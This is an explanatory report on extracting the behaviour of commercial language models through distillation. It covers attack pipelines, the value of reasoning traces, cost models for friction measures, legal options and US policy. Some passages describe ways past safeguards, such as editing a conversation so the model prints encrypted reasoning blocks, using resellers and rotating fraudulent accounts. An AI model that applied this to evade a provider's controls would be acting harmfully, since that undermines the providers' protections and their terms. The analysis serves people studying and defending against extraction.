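# How well friction works against model extraction: access controls, wrappers and resellers of language models

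## What is model extraction, and what does friction mean here?

Model extraction means copying a deployed model's behaviour by querying it, without access to its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The extractor sends prompts, saves the replies and trains another model on them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest language models on servers they control, and customers exchange only prompts and outputs with those servers. An extractor needs only the outputs, which are available through a subscription or an application programming interface (API). A subscription gives one person a chat window or a coding tool for a monthly fee, within usage limits. An API lets a customer's own software send requests, and the provider bills by volume.

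The usual way to extract a language model is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Most distillation is lawful. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Distillation becomes a problem when a competitor distils a company's model without permission. In the same document, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this across more than 16 million exchanges.

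### From prompts to a student

Researchers often call the model being copied the "victim" and the copy the "surrogate", while others call them the teacher and the student, but the procedure is the same. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) split it into acquiring queries, interacting with the victim, training the surrogate and evaluating it. Filtering the replies comes after collecting them and before training.

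Prompts for extraction can come from existing collections. Liu and colleagues took questions, without the answers, from logged user conversations and public question sets in mathematics, general knowledge, common sense and science. They also tested methods that construct prompts. Model Leeching puts sampled questions into templates, and QEDKS expands a few seed questions with follow-ups. Copying a model's general ability requires a broad range of prompts, while copying one skill requires many variations of similar prompts. Anthropic gives an example of the narrower kind, a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and asks for fully reasoned insights. The prompt looks ordinary on its own but becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variants arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

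Next, the extractor's software submits each prompt and stores the reply. The provider is involved only at this stage, where it sees the queries and controls what it sends back. It cannot control what happens to a reply after delivery.

The extractor then filters out text that would teach the student badly. If a problem has a known answer, the extractor can discard wrong replies or ask again. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) also deleted repetitive passages from the collected text, which required no further queries.

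The extractor usually trains the student by supervised fine-tuning, starting from a smaller model that already handles language well and adjusting its weights until it assigns high probability to the teacher's reply for each prompt. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the student M′ as the model that minimises the sum of L(M′(x), y) over all collected pairs, where x is a prompt, y is the teacher's reply and L measures how far the student's output is from that reply. One alternative pairs the teacher's reply with the student's own attempt and trains the student to prefer the teacher's.

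Tests of a student model measure its capability, which is how well it does on tasks it has not seen, and its fidelity, which is how closely its behaviour matches the teacher's. A student that solves the same problems in its own way has high capability but low fidelity. Liu and colleagues found that six extraction methods ranked differently depending on which measure was used. A company that wants a competitive product presumably cares mostly about capability.

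Laboratory versions of this procedure are small. Liu and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to copy a 70-billion-parameter one, and gave most of their extractors 1,000 queries and the largest 10,000. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to one company, MiniMax, which is more than a thousand times the largest number of queries in that study. Academic results show how extraction works but are a weak guide to what a well-funded campaign can achieve.

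### Thefts that resemble extraction

Stealing the weights means copying the model file itself, through a break-in or with an insider's help. The thief gets the exact model, while an extractor has to train a student model that only approximates it but never has to enter the provider's systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, makes this distinction in describing one extraction operation. The operators obtained the model's hidden reasoning by manipulating their interactions with it, without breaking encryption, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations.

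In parameter recovery, the attacker also queries the model, but tries to learn the numbers inside it rather than copy what it can do. Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, but consider partial recovery a real risk. In training data extraction, the attacker gets a model to output text it memorised, such as email addresses and phone numbers, which harms the people whose details were in the data.

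Zhao and colleagues include parameter recovery and training-data extraction in model extraction, while Liu and colleagues limit the term to copying a model's behaviour. Providers also mean this kind of copying when they complain of distillation attacks.

### Why some replies teach more than others

The answer to a hard problem may be a single number, and a student model trained on it learns little about how to reach it. The reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, shows those steps. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write a trace as r = (s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, a), where each s is an intermediate step and a is the final answer. Training on the whole sequence gives the student something to imitate at every step, which is why *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes traces as dense supervision.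 In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic ranks transcripts of Claude's reasoning as the most valuable data a distiller can collect. Providers now mostly hide, summarise or encrypt reasoning traces.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment that tested how much more a student model learns from a teacher model's exact reasoning traces than from what users normally see. OpenAI trained copies of one pretrained student on the teacher's work. One version had the exact reasoning, while the other had only final responses, summaries of the reasoning and tool interactions. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with exact traces usually did better after fine-tuning. After further training, it led only at the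 highest level of computing power tested, and with less computing power, the other student did better. OpenAI has an interest in protecting its traces, and these results are its own. Because the other student had summaries, the experiment doesn't show how far a student trained on answers alone would fall behind.

Tool use is valuable for a similar reason. When a model works as an agent, running code or searching files over many steps, the record shows which tools it chose, what it sent them, what they returned and how it recovered from mistakes. The finished result contains almost none of this. Anthropic reported that all three campaigns it exposed in February 2026 targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding.

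An extractor can instead ask the teacher to grade work against a rubric, then use the grade as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which the student makes its own attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way. Grading gives the student feedback on its own errors, including ones the teacher would never make and that a collection of the teacher's answers therefore wouldn't cover. A useful grade can also be very short, so hiding the teacher's reasoning probably protects less against this method than against others.

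### Friction and hard barriers

Friction is any measure that makes extraction require more money, time or skill, or carry more risk, without making it impossible. A hard barrier would stop extraction regardless of the attacker's resources, but the only one available to providers is to keep the model off the market. Selling access makes extraction inherently hard to prevent, because a reply good enough for a paying customer is usually also a good training example, and the provider loses control of it once it is delivered.

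RAND's short guide *Model Extraction* rates the difficulty of extraction as low to moderate and calls it relatively easy without access controls or query limits, which implies that these safeguards make it harder. Providers describe their aims in similar terms. Anthropic, for example, wrote in February 2026 of making attacks harder to execute. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that, on the company's own early evidence, its newer methods cut harvested data by 90 to 99%. Even if that estimate is right, attackers would still get 1 to 10% of the data.

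Even encryption is only friction against extraction as a whole, because customers can still buy a model's final answers, tool calls and grades. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that the API returns Claude's reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer's software sends back on each turn so that the model keeps its context. Extractors could get the reasoning without breaking the encryption, by editing the conversation before a block so that the model printed the block's contents. Anthropic now rejects requests in which that earlier material has changed, unless the developer agrees to have the affected blocks dropped. On some models the rule covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 it covers everyone. The new check may close this route completely.

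The measures differ in what they make scarce for the extractor.

- Permission. Terms of use forbid training competing models on the outputs, and regional bans exclude whole markets. These rules stop firms that obey them and add legal risk for firms that do not.
- Accounts. Identity checks make an account harder to open, quotas limit what it can yield, and bans shorten its life.
- Information. The provider hides, summarises or encrypts reasoning, or withholds technical detail such as the probability the model gave to each token (a word or fragment of a word).
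- Usefulness. The provider changes the outputs so that a student learns less from them while ordinary users still get useful answers. This is output perturbation. A joint advisory by three US agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), recommends it against suspected distillers.

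Monitoring applies to all of these, but it hinders the extractor only when the provider acts on a suspicious pattern with a ban or an altered reply. Watermarks and fingerprints are hidden statistical signals that a student model may inherit from the teacher model's text. They can leave the copy as capable as before, but they add a risk of exposure. They belong with permission because they are a way to prove that someone broke the rules.

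### Two budgets and an interface profile

Whether a measure works depends on who is trying to get past it. Libon and colleagues use three quantities to describe an extractor, and we can use them to compare measures that otherwise have little in common.

The query budget, Q, is the total number of calls the extractor can make to the teacher. The data budget, D, is the number of distinct prompts available. Most earlier work assumed one call per prompt and so did not distinguish the two. The distinction matters because an extractor with more calls than prompts can send the same prompt several times and keep the best reply, while one with more prompts than calls has to choose which prompts to send. In their experiments, Libon and colleagues held D at 5,231 school mathematics problems and increased Q from 5,231 to four times that number.

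The interface profile, P, is what the provider's interface lets a user send and what it returns. The user can send a prompt, settings that control randomness, and sometimes a "prefill", which is the opening words of the model's reply. The interface returns text and possibly token probabilities or tool calls. The provider may filter, shorten or summarise what passes through. Profiles change between model generations. Anthropic removed prefill starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and many providers have restricted token probabilities that they once gave out freely.

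| What becomes scarcer | Typical measures | Where the measure acts |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Terms of use, regional bans | Query budget: zero for firms that comply, dearer for those that go around |
| Accounts | Identity checks, quotas, bans | Query budget: fewer calls per account, and a higher price for each new account |
| Information | Hidden, summarised or encrypted reasoning; withheld probabilities; limits on editing a conversation | Interface profile |
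| Usefulness | Altered outputs | The training value of each reply, so that the same lesson takes more of the query budget |

No row in the table acts directly on the data budget, because the extractor supplies the prompts. The budget is still a real limit, since Libon and colleagues point out that good prompts are expensive to produce at scale. Monitoring tightens it a little, because a provider that flags repetitive prompts pushes extractors towards more varied ones. But extractors can also use part of their query budget to have the teacher model write prompts. Anthropic says distillers sometimes want Claude to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning.

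Libon and colleagues deliberately count everything done on the extractor's own machines as free, including filtering and training the student, because a provider cannot control it. That is sensible for testing a defence, but it means that Q, D and P together do not add up to the price of an extraction.

An extractor's query budget can come from accounts that others opened. A wrapper is a product built on another company's model that sends its users' requests through the wrapper's own account. A translation layer is software that converts requests and replies between the formats of different providers, so that one program can use any of them. A router is a service that chooses which of several providers to send each request to. All three have ordinary lawful uses, from building a customer-service assistant to keeping a product running when one provider fails. A reseller sells access to a provider's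 model without authorisation, and in the Chinese market is often called a "transfer station". When a request comes through a wrapper, a router or a reseller, the account that the provider can check, limit or ban may belong to the intermediary rather than to the person who wrote the prompt.

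## What does extraction cost, and how much must friction add to matter?

An extractor pays for exchanges with the teacher model (one exchange is a prompt and its reply), for the accounts that carry them, for prompts, and for filtering the replies and training the student. It also runs a legal risk, which has a price even if no court ever acts. As a sum:

C = Q × p + A × a + W + T + L

Q is the number of exchanges and p is the price of each. A is the number of accounts and a is the price of each. W is the cost of writing or buying prompts, and T is the cost of filtering and training. L is the expected legal loss, the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size.

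Each kind of friction raises a different part of the sum. Identity checks raise a, quotas and bans raise A, and altered or shortened outputs raise Q. Terms of use raise L if someone enforces them. Providers can do very little to change W and T.

How much a measure adds to the total cost depends on how large the affected term already is. If a term makes up a share s of the total, and a measure raises that term by a fraction g, the total rises by s × g. Doubling a term that is 3% of the total adds 3%, which a company would barely notice. A 25% increase in a term that is 80% of the total adds 20%.

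### A worked example

The campaigns that Anthropic exposed in February 2026 involved over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 accounts. Suppose each exchange has 1,000 tokens of input at $5 per million tokens and 2,000 tokens of output at $25 per million. Sixteen million exchanges would then cost $80,000 for input and $800,000 for output, a total of $880,000, or 5.5 cents per exchange.

| Price of one account | Total with 24,000 accounts | Total if accounts last half as long (48,000 accounts) |
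|---|---|---|
| $1 | $904,000 | $928,000 |
| $10 | $1.12 million | $1.36 million |
| $50 | $2.08 million | $3.28 million |

If each account costs $1, the accounts add about 3% to the cost of the exchanges, and bans add little. If each account costs $50, the accounts more than double the total cost, and bans that halve how long an account lasts add another $1.2 million.

The average account in this example carries about 667 exchanges, or $37 of usage, so an account price of $37 would double the bill. An exchange costs p + a/n, where p is the usage price per exchange, a is the price of an account, and n is the number of exchanges an account yields before it is lost. Identity checks raise a and bans lower n, so their effects multiply. Doubling a and halving n makes the account part of the bill four times as large.

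This result depends on the assumed length of an exchange, because longer exchanges use more tokens and make the price of an account matter less. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when he wrote about the disclosures in his newsletter Interconnects. That gave him 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax, the two companies behind almost all the traffic. At the same prices and input-output split as above, those tokens would cost roughly $2.8 million to $7.3 million. Accounts at $50 each would add only 16 to 44% to that cost.

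Extraction cost also depends on how the provider charges. Lambert noted that Anthropic hadn't confirmed whether the traffic came through the API, the chat app or its coding tool, Claude Code. On a flat-fee subscription, an extra exchange costs nothing until the user reaches a limit, and the whole fee is part of the account price. A ban partway through a paid month therefore directly raises the largest part of the extraction cost.

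In the example, an extractor paying API prices spends the most on output tokens, so the most damaging friction is whatever reduces the useful material in each reply. Anthropic's newer safeguards may do this, since the company reports a 90 to 99% cut in the reasoning tokens distillers obtained, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If an extractor had to buy 10 times the traffic to get the same data, the $880,000 would become $8.8 million, and at 100 times, $88 million. But Anthropic's figure measures what distillers obtained, not what they spent, so some of the drop could come from distillers who gave up or went elsewhere.

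Charging for blocked queries works similarly. Anthropic bills persistent abusers for queries it blocks, according to The Tribune. If a provider charges a price p for every query and blocks a share b of an extractor's queries, each successful query costs the extractor p/(1 − b). Blocking half the queries doubles that cost, and blocking 90% multiplies it by ten.

### How much data a useful student needs

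One early estimate made extraction look almost free. In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) copied ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's performance on a single task, answering questions about a short passage by picking out the right words. They sent it the roughly 100,000 questions in SQuAD, a public dataset, and got 83,335 usable replies in 48 hours for $50. They estimated that a commercial labelling service would have charged $3,600. The best model they trained on the replies gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time. It matched the correct answer exactly on 75% of questions, compared with 74% for ChatGPT.

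This $50 extraction of ChatGPT is now mostly of historical interest. The student was a small language model that could only answer SQuAD-style questions, and SQuAD already came with correct answers written by people. Comparison models that Birch and colleagues trained on those answers did about as well as the extracted ones. The $50 therefore bought cheap labels and some resemblance to ChatGPT, but a student could have learned the same ability from public data.

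More recent laboratory work covers more skills with fewer prompts. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter student on a 14-billion-parameter teacher's replies to 10,000 prompts: 3,000 on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 general instructions. With no defence in place, the student solved 67.8% of the problems in a competition mathematics test and 91.5% of those in a programming test. Jiang chose a student that was already capable, so these scores include abilities it had before this training. Jiang estimates that copying capabilities costs tens of dollars for a few thousand queries.

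Commercial models need far more. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert puts the datasets that developers use for supervised fine-tuning at around a million prompts with high-quality replies. His institute's open model, Olmo 3, used 20 billion tokens at this stage, and he considers ten times as much very reasonable. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used 6.4 billion tokens. At the assumed $25 per million output tokens, a dataset of R1's size would cost $160,000 and one of Olmo 3's size $500,000.

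The next table applies the example's 5.5 cents per exchange and 667 exchanges per account to several dataset sizes. Replies that contain full reasoning are longer than 2,000 tokens, so the table probably understates the cost of collecting them.

| Dataset or campaign | Exchanges | Cost of exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang's three-skill student | 10,000 | $550 | 15 |
| DeepSeek's use of Claude, as counted by Anthropic | 150,000 | $8,250 | 225 |
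| A typical fine-tuning set, on Lambert's estimate | 1 million | $55,000 | 1,500 |
| MiniMax's use of Claude, as counted by Anthropic | 13 million | $715,000 | 19,500 |

These figures are sizes of datasets and campaigns, so they don't show how much worse a student would be with half the data. More data doesn't reliably help, either. Lambert says that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. Some skills may not need any teacher data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained to reason with no teacher examples. It worked, though it was less efficient and behaved a little oddly.

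### Why limits on volume hurt broad copying more

Suppose a provider limits each account to 500 exchanges a day, which would already annoy some honest business customers. Someone who wants 10,000 examples of one skill can still collect them from a single account in 20 days. Someone who wants 13 million exchanges covering many skills would need 71 years with one account, or 26 days with a thousand. That person has to open, pay for and replace accounts in bulk, and each new one gives the provider another chance to notice that the accounts belong together.

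A limit must be severe to stop even the broad extractor. Cutting MiniMax's 13 million exchanges by 90% would leave 1.3 million, still more than Lambert's figure for a whole fine-tuning set. A 99% cut would leave 130,000, slightly less than DeepSeek's total, and Lambert expected DeepSeek's data to have a negligible effect on its next model. The cut needed to reduce a broad campaign to a narrow one is therefore somewhere between 90% and 99%.

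Lambert thinks fine-tuning on a stronger model's replies helps most when a developer enters a new domain, and gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. An extractor with a limited number of queries would presumably use them on gaps like this and get everything else from cheaper models, so a volume limit would remove the least valuable exchanges first.

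### What the extractor would otherwise pay

Extraction makes sense for a company as long as it costs less than the result is worth and less than the next best way to get that result. To deter the company, friction has to raise the cost of extraction to at least the lower of those two amounts.

Friction seems unable to raise the cost of extraction enough to matter when that cost is compared with the full cost of developing a frontier model. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. The $880,000 query bill in the example is about one twenty-thousandth of that. CNAS puts a single large training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, so friction would have to multiply the query bill more than a hundredfold to match even the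 low end of that range.

But after collecting a model's replies, the extractor still has to do most of the development. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the Chinese companies that American providers accuse of distillation, still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. Copying and other ways of learning from rivals haven't removed that expense. The more a company spends on development, the less friction adds to its total cost in percentage terms. If it spends $20 million on its own training, doubling an $880,000 query bill raises the total by only about 4%.

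The cost of extraction is more fairly compared with the cost of other training data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that Western companies also distil, but from people, by paying data firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning. The essay calls distilling from models "vastly cheaper", with much of the same quality, and says Zyphra prefers it for that reason, but gives no price per example. The only direct price comparison here is from Birch and colleagues, whose labelling service would have cost 72 times as much as ChatGPT, though for very simple work in 2023. If a similar ratio holds for expert reasoning, a provider could make extraction ten times as expensive and it would still cost less than paying experts.

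Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, are a much cheaper substitute. They show their full reasoning, and a company that runs one on its own computers needs no account. Epoch AI finds that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. An extractor that friction drives away from Claude or GPT can therefore switch to a teacher about four months behind. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that Nvidia's Nemotron models already learn in large part from Chinese open-weight models. If one company extracts from a closed model and releases its student openly, every other company gets much of the benefit without facing the friction. CNAS makes this point about Chinese developers.

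### How much does distillation contribute?

How much an extractor would pay depends on how much the data improves its model, and people who train models disagree about this. Lambert, the best-known doubter, doesn't think distillation is a crucial factor in what Chinese laboratories can do. He accepts that the volume of data attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, and that distillation can help a laboratory catch up quickly in an area where it has no training pipeline of its own.

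His main reason is the growing role of reinforcement learning, usually on problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert says the model has to learn from its own attempts at these problems, not another model's outputs, and that generating the attempts takes most of the computing power at this stage. Distilled data is used mainly in supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage that he calls the start of a long process. As developers put more into reinforcement learning, distillation accounts for a smaller share of the model's final performance.

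The teacher model can still grade the student's attempts, but Lambert doubts that this matters much, because models are unreliable graders and the strongest ones are too expensive to use for grading. He interprets DeepSeek's grading requests as a small experiment.

The strongest model is not always the best teacher. According to Lambert, teams building open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to the strongest models, and a smaller, unexpected model often works better. If so, protecting the newest flagship does less than its maker might hope.

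A small amount of distilled data could have a large effect on the final model, so its share of the training tokens could be a poor guide to its value. I think the best argument for this is CNAS's account of how the training stages build on each other. Reinforcement learning strengthens only successful attempts, so the student model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Fine-tuning it first on a better model's replies lets it solve more problems from the start of reinforcement learning, and it then learns from harder ones.

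*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* accepts that the student needs some initial success but says this usually isn't the obstacle. A developer can sample many attempts from its own model, keep the correct ones, train on those and repeat, though this takes some computing power. According to the essay, the real difficulties are building varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on and checking answers accurately. This seems right for mathematics and programming, where models already solve plenty of problems. It's less convincing in a new domain where the student solves almost nothing, and Lambert also expects distillation to help there.

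CNAS also infers that the campaigns bring a return from the fact that firms run them. These are capable firms in a fiercely competitive market, and it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for them to run such campaigns without one. That is some evidence, but the cost model weakens it. If a campaign costs about a million dollars, paying for it shows only that the firm expects more than a million dollars of benefit, and AI companies spend that much on experiments that fail.

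CNAS also overstates its argument from volume. It writes that the extracted tokens, even divided among the three companies, exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". Divided evenly, Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens would give each company 8 to 21 times R1's 6.4 billion, which is about one order of magnitude. DeepSeek's actual share, at Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, would be 1.5 to 3.8 billion, less than R1's set. However, the extraction figures cover only the campaigns that providers detected and disclosed.

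The remaining evidence is indirect. CNAS cites Wang Xiang, a Fudan University researcher who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts. It also cites limited measurements by Epoch AI in which distillation improved models on particular benchmarks. CNAS adds that China's industry for expert-written data is underdeveloped, and infers that developers may depend on American models instead. The Zyphra essay attributes the same preference for model outputs to price, arguing that China has plenty of experts and that laboratories could hire them if they had to.

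A clean test of how much distillation contributes would train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that no outsider can run this test because the starting model, the developer's own data and the distilled data are all out of reach, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, but we would expect this whether their developers had copied the skills that are easiest to extract or had concentrated on skills that customers pay for. Wildeford and Bearman, who want strong action against distillation, concede that the size of the transfer is unclear and disputed. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes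 before they impose new restrictions.

The answer affects how much friction is enough. If Lambert is right, a moderate price rise may deter extraction, but stopping it would protect only a small part of the provider's lead. If CNAS is right, the protection is worth much more, and extractors will also pay much more to get around it.

Wildeford and Bearman believe that companies went ahead with extraction because the expected cost was trivial compared with the value, and they want the US government to raise that cost through export restrictions and sanctions. This would increase L, which can grow much larger than the other terms. A 1% chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $5 million, more than five times the query bill in the example. Lambert expects Chinese companies to continue even if legal penalties follow.

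## Do terms of use and regional bans stop extraction?

Terms of use mostly stop companies that have something to lose by breaking a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their outputs to train competing models. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, OpenAI allows some exceptions and Anthropic can give permission. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* notes that Google says its usage policies ban distillation. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid unapproved resale, and OpenAI's forbid customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys, the codes that tie a request to a paying account.

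Some researchers have openly published work that these terms appear to forbid. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. An exception or permission might cover some of this work, but the researchers probably wouldn't have published the details if they had feared a lawsuit.

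Extractors had little reason to fear a lawsuit. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that model developers had suspended some accounts but that none had tried to enforce its terms through damages or a court order. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking its terms and regional restrictions but announced no lawsuits at the time (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*).

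### When the extractor never agreed to the terms

Terms of use bind only the people who accept them. An extractor can avoid accepting them by going through a reseller, buying transcripts of other people's conversations, or downloading a public dataset that contains a model's outputs. According to Lawfare, some resellers supply such transcripts to Chinese model makers. Henderson and Lemley point out that paid annotators and ordinary users add model outputs to datasets without anyone knowing.

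Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions on a product, such as a copy of a program, against its later owners. Henderson and Lemley see nothing comparable for model outputs, because the provider disclaims ownership of the text and attaches no contract to it. The provider may have a claim against whoever first obtained the outputs, especially if that person was working with the extractor. But the first recipient is often an individual or a small business, and suing them doesn't stop the company that trained a model on the outputs. Damages would also be hard to calculate.

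### What a provider could sue for

Copyright probably doesn't close this gap. A copyright owner can sue people who never signed anything, but US copyright protects human authorship, and Henderson and Lemley conclude that model outputs are largely not copyrightable. Several providers also assign any rights in an output to the user, while forbidding that user to compete with them.

The lack of copyright weakens the contract claim too. Federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims, including contract claims, that would create much the same rights. In a 2022 case, the lyrics website Genius accused Google of breaching its terms by copying lyrics, which Genius didn't own. The federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim, holding that Genius was in effect claiming a copyright owner's control over copying. Henderson and Lemley call distillation almost exactly the same situation,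 because the model provider is also using a contract to control the copying of text it doesn't own.

Other courts are more willing to enforce contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a term that banned commercial use of a database, and courts that follow that ruling might enforce a ban on training. But in 2024 Judge William Alsup, of the federal district that includes San Francisco, ruled against the social network X in its suit against Bright Data, a company that collects public web data. He objected that X's terms would give it control over material that Congress had left open to others. Henderson and Lemley think bans on competing models fail Alsup's test on every point. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in his district, though his ruling doesn't bind other judges there.

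Trade secret law may offer more protection, at least for hidden reasoning. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act covers valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and forbids obtaining it by improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. A provider would struggle to argue that an answer is secret after selling it to the public, but it has a better argument about a reasoning trace that it encrypts and that an extractor obtains through a false account and manipulated prompts.

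Lawyers disagree more about computer-misuse law. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read it narrowly, so someone allowed into a system doesn't violate the Act just by using information there for a forbidden purpose. Henderson and Lemley expect the Act to give providers limited help, but CNAS says that using fraudulent credentials may violate it and amount to wire fraud.

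These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Henderson and Lemley's strongest arguments concern what a customer does with honestly obtained output, while the campaigns that Anthropic exposed used fraudulent accounts. A provider could base a case on the fraud without claiming to own any text. Identity checks and technical blocks would strengthen that case, because an extractor has to lie or break in to get past them.

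Providers may still prefer not to sue. They trained their own models on other people's material, often without permission, and defend this as fair use. Henderson and Lemley warn that a judge could respond to a provider's lawsuit by limiting everyone's power to enforce such terms. When Anthropic published its accusations, critics compared the extraction to the company's own training practices, and Lichtenberg notes that it had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses the US government of similar inconsistency for defending American training on the world's writing while condemning Chinese training on American outputs.

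### Regional bans

OpenAI didn't officially offer its API in China, but many developers there connected anyway until the company began blocking them in July 2024. Chinese competitors, including Alibaba and Zhipu, offered these developers free usage or help switching. For a firm that only needed a working chatbot, changing suppliers was probably easier than hiding its location.

The ban did not keep output from new OpenAI models out of Chinese training data. OpenAI released o1 about two months after the ban took effect, so the Shanghai researchers must have obtained their 5,000 answers while it was in force, perhaps through an account or a colleague abroad.

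In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional ban to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms in unsupported regions such as China, even if the companies operate elsewhere. This closes a route through foreign subsidiaries, but only at Anthropic. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Atlantic Council explains that export law allowed this, although all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military. OpenAI says it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. In June 2026 it suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation.

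A company with foreign customers and auditors has good reasons to comply with these rules. Some Chinese developers seem to want to know what is allowed. One person told Reuters that developers had asked China's industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection for training begins. But they were asking about Beijing's rules, and may care much less about Anthropic's.

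A ban may add little cost for a determined extractor. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in a Beijing office building who take payment in yuan and forward requests to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. Lawfare reports that Chinese users pay as much as 70 to 90% below official prices for Claude through such resellers.

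Regional bans can help extractors. Students, professors and programmers who can't buy access directly buy it from resellers, and their money sustains the resellers that extractors also use. Their ordinary questions also make extraction traffic harder to spot. A ban does give the provider a simpler reason to close an account, since the provider only has to show where the user is or who owns the company, not that anyone trained a model.

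### What governments have done

The US government has so far responded to distillation more with warnings than with penalties. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, the White House science office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The office promised to help American companies defend themselves and to hold the offenders accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

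In July, Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation and said sanctions would be "on the table". The NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory in September. When Reuters asked for comment in mid-November, Commerce still pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's.

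The US government has also tried controlling access to models directly. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models to comply with a Commerce Department directive. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. The Atlantic Council says the government then went back to letting each company decide whom to serve.

Several bills would go further:

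- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would have the State Department identify extractors and publish a list of them. It would also authorise sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April 2026.
- The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) has passed the House. It would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled equipment when its use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, according to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. CNAS believes it would also cover access to models through an API.
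- A bipartisan proposal would have the federal standards agency, NIST, write guidance on countering distillation. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported it on 22 October.

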